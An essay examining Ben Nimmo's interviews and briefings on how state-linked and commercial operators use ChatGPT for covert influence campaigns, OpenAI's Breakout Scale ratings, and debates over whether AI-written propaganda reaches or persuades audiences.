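# Ben Nimmo's interviews and talks on AI-enabled influence operations

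## Who Ben Nimmo is and how he presents OpenAI's findings

Ben Nimmo is a British investigator at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He looks for covert influence operations among the users of its models. A covert influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI hired Nimmo in February 2024 and published its first report on such operations that May. Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations tied to Russia, China* (2024), a story by NPR's Shannon Bond, described the five networks in the report, which worked from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. OpenAI has continued to publish these threat reports, which describe the misuse it has found and the accounts it has banned, and it usually has Nimmo explain them.

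Nimmo's career partly explains why people listen to him. He studied medieval languages and literature, then reported from the Baltic states for the news agency Deutsche Presse-Agentur. In 2007 a rioter in Estonia smashed his nose after Russian state broadcasters stoked a local dispute. He became a NATO press officer in 2011 and began working on influence operations full time after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. He then helped found the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He ran investigations at Graphika, a social media research firm, where he gave the Chinese network Spamouflage its name in 2019. From February 2021 he led threat intelligence at Meta. Cat Zakrzewski told most of this story in The Washington Post's *This threat hunter chases U.S. foes exploiting AI to sway the election* (2024), which The Nightly, an Australian newspaper,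 reprinted as *Meet the Russian troll hunter who doesn’t trust kettles in US hotels*. When Nimmo went to Washington in June 2024 to brief security officials, he found that they had printed, highlighted and tabbed his first OpenAI report.

Nimmo deliberately talks about technology as an outsider. In OpenAI's *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), a recorded conversation with CNN's Jim Sciutto, he recalled that around 2015 he had to work out from first principles what a Twitter bot was, and then realised that most people were in his position rather than an engineer's. His coinages reflect this. He divides a scam into a "ping" (the message out of the blue), a "zing" (the rush of fear or excitement) and a "sting" (the demand for money or data). His name for a Russian operation that mistakenly posted ChatGPT's refusal messages was Bad Grammar. This style makes him easy to quote, but it also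 means that his listeners learn a good deal about how operators behave and rather little about how OpenAI catches them.

### Where he speaks

Many of Nimmo's published remarks come from press calls that OpenAI holds around the release of a threat report. Each reporter prints a sentence or two, so articles from the same call can quote quite different remarks. In June 2026 OpenAI described two groups of Chinese-speaking users who had used ChatGPT to make posts and cartoons against US tariffs and data centres. In Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026), Nimmo remarks on the irony of using American AI to meddle in a debate about American AI. In Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026), he says the operation did not create the debate, which "existed already". Axios also reported that OpenAI had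 apparently never before seen a China-linked operation use its models to address data centres, but it credited this claim to an unnamed company official, so the claim can't be attributed to Nimmo.

In February 2026, Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* and Sean Lyngaas's CNN article *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* both quoted Nimmo calling China's pursuit of its critics abroad "industrialized". The wording is nearly the same because both reporters were quoting the same briefing, so it would be a mistake to count the quotes as two separate remarks.

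Reporters can put some of OpenAI's findings in context. Lyngaas quoted Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Bond set Nimmo's remarks beside a threat report that Meta had published the day before. But reporters don't have access to the ChatGPT accounts themselves, and sometimes they don't have the names of those involved. Reuters noted that OpenAI traced one of the June 2026 groups to a Chinese tech company that did government work, but did not name the firm. Nimmo tends to say when he is guessing. According to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), he told reporters it was unclear why one Chinese group had mentioned several different AI models. "Maybe they wanted to break up their signal," he said, adding that there could be plenty of other reasons.

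Profiles can include information that a company briefing leaves out. Zakrzewski reported that Nimmo was one of only a handful of people investigating threats full time at OpenAI, while Meta had a far larger team, and quoted an academic who thinks working for OpenAI gives him a reason to play down impact. Vera Bergengruen's 2024 profile for TIME is much shorter and includes no named critic. TIME disclosed in the text that OpenAI is its licensing and technology partner. The quotations are presumably accurate, but the profile is better evidence of what Nimmo said than of whether he was right.

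Nimmo's longest written answers are in a question-and-answer interview with EUvsDisinfo, a project of the European Union's diplomatic service, from some time after October 2025. The interviewer also asked about topics beyond his own casework, such as whether hostile states can plant propaganda in the material chatbots learn from. Nimmo said he had to be careful with specifics about how AI helps him investigate, and he declined to share operational details about how OpenAI keeps propaganda networks out of its training data.

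OpenAI's own Forum, a series of online events, gives Nimmo the most time and the friendliest setting. His conversation with Sciutto in October 2025 lasted about half an hour and took no audience questions. The host attributed this to logistics and the speakers' availability, and said it would not be the norm. Sciutto is a journalist, but he was there as OpenAI's guest. Some of the memorable phrases came from him, including his description of AI as a "force multiplier" for existing operations. Nimmo answered that he had seen "evolution rather than revolution", meaning that operators fit AI into the work they already do.

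OpenAI (2026) did take questions at a June 2026 session, *Inside OpenAI's Investigation into Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Debates*, though everybody on the panel worked for the company: Nimmo, his fellow investigator Albert Zhang, and the moderator, Chris Nicholson of the global affairs team. Much of the strongest language is Nicholson's. Near the end he summed up the situation by saying that Americans with legitimate opinions were "getting influenced". Nimmo began to agree and then corrected himself. People *could* be manipulated, if they saw the posts at all, and in this case OpenAI had caught the operations before they had any impact. (The published transcript switches its speaker labels around partway through, so anyone quoting it has to work out from the order of the conversation who is talking.)

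Nimmo's talks for other organizations are less well documented. DFRLab hosted him on Zoom in December 2024 for *A Beginner’s Guide to AI for OSINT with Ben Nimmo* (2024). OSINT is open-source intelligence, or investigation using public material. The event page has a title, a ninety-minute slot and a biography that still lists him at Graphika.

Nimmo also repeats himself. In both his October 2025 Forum talk and his EUvsDisinfo interview, he used the phrase "evolution rather than revolution" and described how investigators learned to recognise earlier AI-made profile pictures, in which the eyes were always in the same place. Finding one of his claims in four outlets is weak evidence for it, because the only source is usually Nimmo, drawing on records that OpenAI holds.

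### Deception as the test

Nimmo treats deception as the defining feature of an influence operation. OpenAI's definition, as Michigan Public gave it in May 2024, covers attempts to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes without revealing the true identity or intentions of the people responsible. It doesn't require false statements. At the OpenAI session in June 2026, Nimmo described the Russian troll farm of the years before ChatGPT, where a couple of hundred people in a room in St Petersburg ran social media accounts while posing as Americans. He said most of their posts were neither false nor especially hateful, but expressed opinions, such as a preference for one candidate over another. The harm came from Russians pretending to be Americans and giving the false impression that many Americans held those opinions.

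He then compared two requests to ChatGPT. In the first, Nicholson supports a candidate but can't think of the words, so he asks for a tweet and posts it from his own account. Nimmo has no objection to that, since Nicholson is using AI as a writing aid. In the second, somebody associated with Chinese law enforcement asks for almost exactly the same tweet, in English, and a fake account posts it, which is election interference. The model receives very similar requests in both cases, and the two tweets could be identical. OpenAI could train the model to refuse, but the model would then have to refuse everybody who wants help with a political post, which Nimmo called overkill.

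The investigators have to look at everything around the text. When an audience member asked which signals they could describe publicly, the answer included the language of the prompts, the user's time zone, the topics the user concentrates on and whatever else the user tells the model. In the typical Chinese case, people in mainland China write prompts in Chinese, and accounts posing as Americans then post in English about very specific political topics, a pattern that doesn't look like an ordinary person with an opinion. The investigators also have to argue against their own suspicions by asking whether the user could just be somebody in their own country, commenting for their own reasons. They present the evidence to colleagues and need internal approval, and they drop some cases halfway through.

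In principle, this test applies regardless of viewpoint. Zhang said Xi Jinping would be welcome to criticise American data centres in his own name, but that doing it through a fake American account would be a problem. Operations that target their own country also count, and Nimmo mentioned examples from Rwanda and the Philippines.

The test also does not settle attribution, meaning who is behind an operation and how confident anyone can be about it. In the 2025 OpenAI conversation, Nimmo described a Russian operation called Stop News, which attacked Ukraine and praised Russia's role in Africa, closely matching the Kremlin's priorities. But its operators also used ChatGPT to promote small companies in north-western Russia and, later, unlicensed online gambling, which would be odd work for a government agency. Nimmo thought the operation looked more like a PR firm with several clients, and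 warned against assuming that a government runs every operation that serves its interests.

A harder problem is that outsiders can't easily apply the test. Alex Van Buskirk, a public ethics investigator for the city of Oakland, asked the OpenAI panel how anyone without the company's internal data could tell organic political activity from coordinated deception. Zhang first recommended studying how the Chinese Communist Party operates. After Nicholson cut in to say that the question was more general, Zhang suggested looking at who is speaking, why, and whether money or a state is behind them. This is reasonable advice, but it requires finding out what the operator is hiding. OpenAI could see, as a reader on X could not, that the people behind the data centre posts wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese during Beijing business hours.

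### The Breakout Scale

An operation can be thoroughly deceptive and still reach nobody. To judge how far one has got, Nimmo uses a ranking that he developed at Graphika before the 2020 US election, and he told Zakrzewski in 2024 that he still measured impact with it. He set it out in 2020 in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank. (Brookings disclosed there that Nimmo had received access to Facebook data for his wider research, and that Google, Facebook and Twitter gave the institution unrestricted funding.)

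Researchers who expose an influence operation seldom have reliable information on what its operators were trying to achieve, and finding out whether it changed anybody's mind is even harder. To get around this, Nimmo restricted himself to evidence that other researchers can observe and verify from the moment a post appears: which platforms the content is on, how many communities it has entered and who has passed it along. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* says the advantage of this approach is that analysts need not measure changes in the behaviour of the people targeted.

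| Category | How far the content has spread | What moves it up a level |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A second platform or a second community |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Several platforms and several communities together |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Four | Beyond social media, into mainstream media | A celebrity, political candidate or similar figure amplifies it |
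| Five | Amplification by high-profile people | A policy response or other concrete action |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Nothing: this is the top |

In a hypothetical case, fifty fake accounts on X post a cartoon about electricity bills, and only those accounts respond to it. This is Category One. It becomes Category Two if the operators copy the cartoon to Facebook and again only their own accounts respond. It reaches Category Three if real users in a local residents' group and a climate group share it on both sites, Four if a newspaper reprints it as a sign of public anger, Five if a Senate candidate reposts it, and Six if a state regulator opens an inquiry because of it.

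None of these steps depends on the number of views or likes. On the wording of the categories, a post that a million people see inside one community on one platform would still be in Category One, while a national newspaper article that few people read would be in Category Four. Nimmo emphasized who carries the content, and he concluded that journalists, policymakers and celebrities need to know that operators may target them. Category Six, the top level, is a little odd because it mixes reach with danger. An operation can qualify by causing something to happen, or simply by calling for violence, even if nobody is listening.

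EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) compared Nimmo's Breakout Scale with five other frameworks, including EU DisinfoLab's own. Only Nimmo's scale and EU DisinfoLab's framework came with clear instructions for scoring a case, and only Nimmo's counted distinct communities. EU DisinfoLab also distinguished potential impact, which researchers infer from how far content travels online, from effective impact, meaning changed attitudes or actions offline. Up to Category Five, the Breakout Scale measures potential impact.

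That is a sensible proxy for operators who want a mass audience, but some don't. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) makes this objection and quotes the AI company Anthropic, which in April 2025 reported banning a business that ran fake social media personas to push political narratives for paying clients. Anthropic called for new ways to measure operations that work by building relationships and joining communities, and expected to see more of these operations as AI makes them easier. An operator who spends a year befriending a few dozen activists in one online group, only to win their trust, stays in Category One even if they succeed.

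## Low engagement and the fear of AI in elections

Since his first report for OpenAI, Nimmo has argued that propaganda written with AI usually reaches hardly anyone. He describes the change as "evolution rather than revolution", in which AI helps operators produce more text with fewer mistakes and less work. But a post can only persuade people who see it, and a language model doesn't give operators followers, a newspaper or a reputation.

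At OpenAI's June 2026 session, Nimmo explained why operators turned to AI, according to the company's transcript. Social media seemed to let someone on the other side of the world pass for a local with a stolen photo and a false name, but he said Russian and Chinese operations were "legendary for how bad they've been at English". He recalled a Chinese network from around 2018 whose fake Americans posted a YouTube video with a title about the water of American democracy no longer sustaining "the boat of presidential rule". A language model fixes that kind of mistake, but it doesn't bring in viewers. "It's a hard and lonely life for a fake account on social media," Nimmo said, because the account is also competing with all the teenagers who want to be influencers.

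The five operations in the May 2024 report fit this description. According to Michigan Public, Doppelganger, a Russian network known for imitating real news websites, used OpenAI's models to translate articles into English and French and turn them into Facebook posts. Spamouflage used the models to debug code for a website aimed at Chinese dissidents. Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, used them to write articles and comments about the war in Gaza and to invent people to post them. Propagandists did all of these jobs before ChatGPT existed, and none of the five operations relied on AI text alone.

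OpenAI found no sign that any of the five operations had reached a large audience. Some Spamouflage posts got replies only from other Spamouflage accounts, and some of the few real people who responded to the operations called the posts fake. Nimmo said operators would struggle without "the distribution systems to land it in front of people". He also warned against complacency, because operations that have failed for years "can suddenly break out if nobody's looking for them".

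Stop News, the Russian operation that attacked Ukraine and praised Russia's role in Africa, took a lot of work and reached very few people. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), an operator would paste a long Russian text into ChatGPT and ask for a video script, then a French translation, then a search-friendly description and hashtags. Sometimes the operators cut the script into two-sentence pieces and asked for a video prompt for each, apparently to use with another company's model. An AI-generated newsreader presented some of the videos. One caption had a French grammar mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation, so somebody had probably transcribed it from the audio and nobody with good French had checked it.

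In August 2025 the operation's main X account for Africa had 172 followers, and OpenAI could find no post of its with more than four retweets. The newsreader's YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI saw no evidence that anybody had re-shared them or news media had cited them. OpenAI had put Stop News in Category Three of the Breakout Scale, largely because some British websites seemed to have formed "information partnerships" with it. VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers then found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had apparently exploited technical flaws to add their material to the sites without the administrators knowing. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two.

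Nimmo suspected a PR firm because the operators had a sideline in commercial advertising. OpenAI was a little more cautious, describing the mix of work as "consistent with" a commercial company that runs influence operations for hire alongside ordinary advertising. If that is right, it might also explain why the operators carried on with so few readers, since a steady supply of videos may be enough to satisfy a client.

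### One prompt, 57 views or 155,000

Nimmo gave his clearest example in the June 2026 talk. A Russian operation that OpenAI had exposed that February worked partly as a content farm. One user asked ChatGPT for a batch of posts against Ukraine, and various accounts, mainly on X, published them. Once, the user asked for six or seven posts, and the investigators found six of them on X within about half a day. The most viewed post had 155,000 views and the least viewed had 57. The same model had written both at the same time from the same prompt, but the account that published the most viewed post had 800,000 followers, while the other had 800.

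The larger account had 1,000 times as many followers, and its post got about 2,700 times as many views. That is a bit less than three times as many views per follower, which is small compared with the difference in followers and could be due to the wording, X's ranking system or luck. This comparison wasn't an experiment. The two posts had different texts, Nimmo gave figures only for the extremes, and he didn't say how the larger account got its followers or how many of them were real.

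155,000 views is also a decent result for a post that took seconds to write. Even if AI doesn't create an audience, as Nimmo argues, it could still be quite useful to an operator who already has one.

Follower counts don't always predict reach, either. The Stop News newsreader had about 1,900 followers on TikTok, where one video got 63,300 views and another got 87. TikTok shows people many videos from accounts they don't follow, so its recommendations can sometimes give a small account a larger audience. The X example probably doesn't apply to platforms that work this way.

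Influence operations can also get distribution through newspapers, and Nimmo used one case to show how much this matters. Zhang had joked that some of the data centre posts had about three views, from himself, Nimmo and the operator. Nimmo compared these posts with the work of a Russian operation in sub-Saharan Africa, which invented a scholar with a PhD from the University of Bergen in Norway and placed articles under his name in mainstream African media. Nimmo gave no readership figures, but an article in a big South African newspaper will clearly reach more people than a post with three views, and it benefits from any trust readers have in the paper.

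### What he said about elections

Nimmo joined OpenAI in a year when billions of people could vote and many commentators expected AI fakes to disrupt the results. Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official who led national security policy at OpenAI, went with him when he briefed officials in Washington in June 2024. She told Zakrzewski that it was essential to build "muscle memory" while the operators were still making dumb mistakes, because otherwise OpenAI would never catch the sophisticated operators. This is a sensible reason to chase weak operations, but it also suggests that the first ones OpenAI caught may have been clumsier than average.

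In its October 2024 report, published weeks before the US presidential election, OpenAI said it had disrupted about 20 operations and deceptive networks that year. Only four of them targeted elections anywhere in the world, and the total also included an Iranian user refining malware for Android phones. One of the four was an Iranian effort to widen partisan divisions in the United States with social media comments and long articles. Nimmo emphasised that none of the posts had gone viral, but said he was still on high alert because the campaign wasn't over.

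In his interview with Bergengruen, he similarly advised the public to stay alert but calm, keep looking at the evidence and ask, "did it actually go anywhere?" He added that some operators now seemed to be "deliberately trying to get caught", so that people would imagine thousands or millions of others like them. On this view, an operation with no readers can still succeed if news of its discovery convinces voters that fakes are everywhere.

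This is plausible, but it's a claim about motives, and the profile gives no case to support it. Carelessness would look much the same from outside, and Nimmo has plenty of stories about careless operators. The idea is also hard to reconcile with his comparison, in the same interview, of influence operations to bathroom mould that thrives in the dark. Exposure should hurt an operator who needs to stay hidden, but it would help one who wants to frighten people. Publishing an estimate of reach with each exposure partly addresses this problem, since it gives reporters a reason not to treat every discovery as a crisis.

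In June 2026, with the US midterms approaching, an audience member asked the OpenAI panel what the average person should look out for on social media. Nimmo said that influence operations tend to post things designed to make people angry or afraid, because people in that state are easier to manipulate. He advised anybody who reacts that way to a post to stop and ask who might want them to feel it, and why. He admitted that the answer might be a scammer, or just somebody who wants clicks. The advice doesn't depend on spotting signs of AI or other giveaways, which is useful now that the old language errors are disappearing, but plenty of sincere political posts also make people angry or afraid.

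OpenAI exposed two more influence operations on 8 October 2026, less than four weeks before the midterms. Neither mainly targeted the American vote. The Russian operation worked in Latin America, and the Iranian one focused mostly on the US-Iran war and to a lesser degree on American politics, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

### Does OpenAI have a reason to play down impact?

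Darren Linvill, a Clemson University professor who studies disinformation, told Zakrzewski in 2024 that Nimmo "works for a corporation" and so has "certain incentives to downplay the impact". In the article, Nimmo answered by pointing to the Breakout Scale, which he had devised years before he joined OpenAI.

That answer is reasonable but incomplete. Nimmo couldn't have designed the scale to flatter ChatGPT, and anybody can read the criteria and dispute a rating. In the one revision described above, OpenAI lowered its rating of Stop News after outsiders gave it grounds to, which is the opposite of what Linvill's worry would predict. But a fixed scale only constrains how OpenAI scores its evidence. OpenAI still decides which cases to publish and how much detail to give. As Antoniuk (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, OpenAI's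 October 2026 description of the Iranian operation didn't name any of the publications that had run the articles.

OpenAI can only report on operations that it catches, and these may not be typical of all AI-assisted propaganda. A careful operator is harder to catch, and one who uses another company's model may never show up in OpenAI's records. Nimmo also said that the data centre operations had no impact before OpenAI took them down, so their low numbers partly reflect the takedown. It is therefore much safer to say that the operations OpenAI has caught mostly had small audiences than to say that AI propaganda in general does.

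### The October 2026 cases

The two operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* did break out. OpenAI called the Russian one Dark Clark, after Mia Clark, an invented person who fronted a think tank called the Social Research Center. The centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its local staff apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and they produced most of its original material, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors.

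In one of these reports, the operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR found that a Peruvian outlet had reported one such event. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded to Polish coverage of the event by proposing an entry ban on Bandera's avowed supporters.

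OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category Five, the highest rating it had ever given, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) noted. The public record supports the school event, the Polish article and the politician's reaction. The claim that a forged email caused the event comes from the operators, and OpenAI warned that they also took credit for things they had nothing to do with. (If the email did work, one could argue for Category Six, since a school took concrete action because of it.)

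Other fakes drew responses closer to their targets. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group released an audio clip in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT for some of this work, including scripts for audio recordings and fake leaked documents, but OpenAI said AI-made fakes were a minority of the workload.

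Dark Clark is therefore decent evidence for Nimmo's view of distribution. It achieved the widest reach of any operation in OpenAI's records by using hired researchers, forged correspondence and an old grievance between Poles and Ukrainians. But an elaborate front isn't enough by itself to reach a wide audience. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel. The Council on Foreign Relations judged that the operation had built substantial infrastructure but achieved only modest reach, and OpenAI put it at the low end of Category Three.

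The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, is harder to fit into the argument. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles and write pitches to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found almost 100 articles, including republished ones, in about a dozen small and medium outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. Mina (2026) reported in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* that a small Florida newspaper ran an opinion column by "Ervin B. Hoskins", supposedly an American freelance writer. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two.

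The gap between the articles and the comments also seems to support the distribution argument, because the same people used the same tool for both. Linvill, however, told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranians, because it helped them produce English that "looked and felt and read authentic" enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. He thought a similar Iranian operation would have struggled a lot more a few years earlier.

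If Linvill is right, the claim that AI doesn't supply distribution needs a qualification. Good English won't get an account 800,000 followers on X, but an editor decides whether to publish largely by reading the text, so a tool that fixes the text can help an operator reach the editor's readers. It is uncertain how much it helped here. Some of the pieces ran in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anybody can post without prior review, so they aren't evidence that the operators fooled editors. The better evidence comes from Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, which NBC News found had published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. But Russian operators were already running a fake news outlet in 2020, before ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some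 of the work easier.

That line sounds a lot like Nimmo, but it comes from the company's report. The articles by NPR, Antoniuk, Johnson and Agence France-Presse (which The Straits Times carried) don't quote him, though he may well have spoken to other reporters. OpenAI had already given a Category Four rating in February 2025 to a China-origin operation that planted articles criticising the United States in Latin American media, although Johnson described the two cases as the first high-impact campaigns it had reported. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI had found, from the 30 influence operations it had exposed, that those that get into real media tend to spread further than those that rely on fake accounts.

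### Reach and persuasion

CyberScoop called engagement from outsiders an "imperfect but important" indicator of impact, which seems about right. The number of people an operation persuades is roughly the number it reaches multiplied by the share of them it convinces. In Nimmo's example from X, reach varied by a factor of about 2,700. The small account's text would have to be about 2,700 times as convincing as the large account's to persuade as many people, and better writing won't achieve that. For operators who want a mass audience, Nimmo is probably right that distribution matters far more than the quality of the writing.

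OpenAI's audience figures don't show whether AI-written propaganda persuades its readers. To find out, researchers would need to show AI-written and human-written propaganda to comparable groups of people and measure their opinions afterwards. An operation with 57 readers would have the same view count whether it persuaded none of them or ten.

High ratings don't show persuasion either. OpenAI couldn't measure how many people engaged with the articles in the February 2025 case, and thought the operators might have paid to place at least some of them. Many of the Iranian articles drew few comments or reactions. The Polish politician who reacted to the school event in Peru may well have already wanted to keep out Bandera's admirers.

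## Why China features so often in his briefings

Nimmo had been tracking Chinese influence operations for more than four years when he joined OpenAI. *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests* (Nimmo, Eib and Tamora, September 2019) described Spamouflage, a network of accounts on YouTube, Twitter and Facebook that attacked the Hong Kong protesters and Guo Wengui, a Chinese billionaire living in New York. The accounts also posted cat videos, recipes and landscapes between the political posts, apparently as camouflage.

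The operators seem to have bought or hijacked many of the accounts in a hurry. One YouTube channel had over 796,000 views, nearly all of them for episodes of a 1970s British sitcom, *The Good Life*. It posted nothing for more than two years, then in June 2019 posted a video supporting Hong Kong's extradition law, which got 45 views. On Facebook, the investigators found over 120 accounts and pages that liked and shared each other's posts but got almost no likes or shares from anyone else.

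Nimmo and his colleagues took this clumsiness as a sign that no state was behind the network, but later attributions cast doubt on that inference. Meta linked Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, and the FBI attributed some of its activity to a unit of China's Ministry of Public Security, as OpenAI (2024) noted when it banned Spamouflage accounts from its own services.

Nimmo later said Spamouflage was notorious for "never actually convincing real people", which is also a bit too strong. About two years after it first exposed Spamouflage, Graphika reported that the network had begun to break out of its echo chamber of fake accounts.

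Zhang said at the June 2026 session that much of the early activity was in Chinese and targeted Chinese citizens who had got around the censors to talk on Western platforms. In his view, the government was extending its control of domestic social media abroad. Dissidents appear repeatedly in the cases that OpenAI has published since.

### The 2025 briefings

In February 2025 Nimmo presented an operation that OpenAI called Sponsored Discontent. Its operators used ChatGPT to produce English comments attacking Cai Xia, a dissident and former Communist Party school professor, and Spanish articles criticising the United States. Latin American news sites ran the articles, sometimes as sponsored content. According to Axios, Nimmo told reporters that, as far as OpenAI knew, nobody had caught a Chinese operation doing this in Latin America before. He also said that OpenAI could connect the comments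 to the articles only because it could see how the operators used its models.

The same briefing covered Peer Review, whose operators used ChatGPT to write marketing material for a social media monitoring tool. They claimed the tool had sent reports of protests to the Chinese security services. This was surveillance rather than an influence operation, but Nimmo's briefings on China often mix the two.

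By June 2025 Nimmo was describing "a growing range of covert operations using a growing range of tactics". Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries*, another NPR story, reported that four of the ten operations OpenAI had disrupted in the previous three months probably came from China. OpenAI said the four cases included social engineering and cyber threats as well as influence operations, so the figure doesn't measure China's share of AI propaganda.

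One of the four, Sneer Review, posted short comments in English, Chinese and Urdu on TikTok, X, Reddit and Facebook. It often wrote both a post and the replies to it. Its targets included a Taiwanese game in which players try to defeat the Chinese Communist Party. The operators generated critical comments about the game, then a long article claiming it had received widespread backlash.

The network's operators also had ChatGPT write a performance review describing how they had set up and run the operation. The review closely matched the network's behaviour on social media, so it is fairly good evidence of how they worked. It would be much weaker evidence that the operation succeeded, since people write performance reviews to impress their bosses.

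Nimmo said that most of the ten operations had not reached many real people, and that "better tools don't necessarily mean better outcomes".

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to NPR's coverage in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*. She noted that the story's only sources were Nimmo and OpenAI's reports. She argued that it cast OpenAI as the good guy against China, which helps the company lobby against regulation. It also drew attention away from OpenAI's responsibility for the tool the propagandists were using, she said.

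Bender is right about the sourcing, and an outside expert could at least have said how plausible the findings were. But OpenAI's motive for publicising Sneer Review isn't evidence that the operation came from somewhere else. The story also covered cases from several other countries, though the headline named only China.

In October 2025 Nimmo said that the Chinese operations OpenAI had caught more recently were smaller than Spamouflage, which had run very large numbers of accounts, and put more effort into each account. He called this trend counterintuitive. One example was Nine-emdash Line, which OpenAI (2025) described as a small set of ChatGPT accounts "potentially affiliated" with a Chinese operation. The accounts generated posts about Vietnam's environmental impact in the South China Sea, the president of the Philippines, and Hong Kong's democracy activists. Nimmo wondered whether operators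 had grown tired of losing a thousand accounts at once and now wanted to keep one or two alive, but said this was "purely me hypothesizing".

He was just as careful about the most disturbing case in that report. A user probably linked to a Chinese government entity had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system to monitor the travel of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. As Nimmo understood it, the system would match plane and train bookings against lists of people of interest. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had used its models to build the system, and couldn't tell whether anyone had built it without them.

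Nimmo reasoned that people still drawing up plans for a system don't have it yet. He is probably right, but an agency could also write a proposal to expand a system it already runs. In its June 2026 report, OpenAI dropped Nimmo's "likely" and wrote that "Chinese government entities" had asked for the proposal.

### One diary, hundreds of operators

The case that Nimmo called "industrialized" came from a single ChatGPT account. Its user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, had the model edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations". OpenAI summarised the reports in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). According to one draft, 300 operators worked on influence operations in the user's province alone. Other drafts mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. The user referred to more than 100 tactics, including hacking dissidents' livestreams and using forged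 evidence to get their accounts suspended. Operators supposedly once posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law.

How much of this should we believe? OpenAI could check some of it against the open internet:

- The user described a campaign to fake the death of the dissident Jie Lijian with an obituary and photos of a gravestone. Voice of America had reported exactly such a hoax in 2023.
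- The user described a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents, under a name meaning "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same phrase was the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in May 2024.
- The user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user came back with a status report on the campaign, and OpenAI found the hashtag it mentioned on X, Pixiv and Blogspot.

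These matches make it very likely that the user had inside knowledge of real operations. They don't verify the claims about staff numbers or immigration officials, and OpenAI said it could neither prove nor disprove all of the user's claims.

The campaign against Takaichi did badly. None of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views, and the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. In another update, the user, who had every reason to make the numbers look good, wrote that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms and that fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments.

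But some of these tactics don't need an audience to silence a critic. The user claimed that operators had provoked another dissident, Hui Bo, into arguing with them on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025, although OpenAI couldn't confirm that the complaints were the reason.

Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, wrote in the company's newsletter, *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, that anyone still measuring Chinese operations by likes and retweets was "missing the point", and proposed looking at institutional capacity instead. This seems to conflict with Nimmo's usual emphasis on reach, but I think they can both be right. Reach is a good measure of propaganda aimed at the Japanese public, but a bad one for a campaign to frighten one person. Nimmo seemed to accept this at the briefing, where,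 according to Lyngaas, he said the campaign was "not just about trolling".

"Smaller" and "industrialized" don't really conflict either. In October, Nimmo was describing the networks that OpenAI had caught using its models. In February, he was describing a whole system that one user had reported on, little of which ran on ChatGPT. The user's reports mentioned Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on local machines, and the posts that OpenAI found online didn't appear to come from its own models. A large bureaucracy made up of many provincial teams could look to OpenAI like a series of small networks.

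This also means the trend towards smaller networks could partly be an illusion, because the teams that make thousands of accounts may use other tools. The user's unit was still losing accounts by the hundred in late 2025, which wouldn't happen if its operators were carefully maintaining only one or two.

### Data Center Bandwagon

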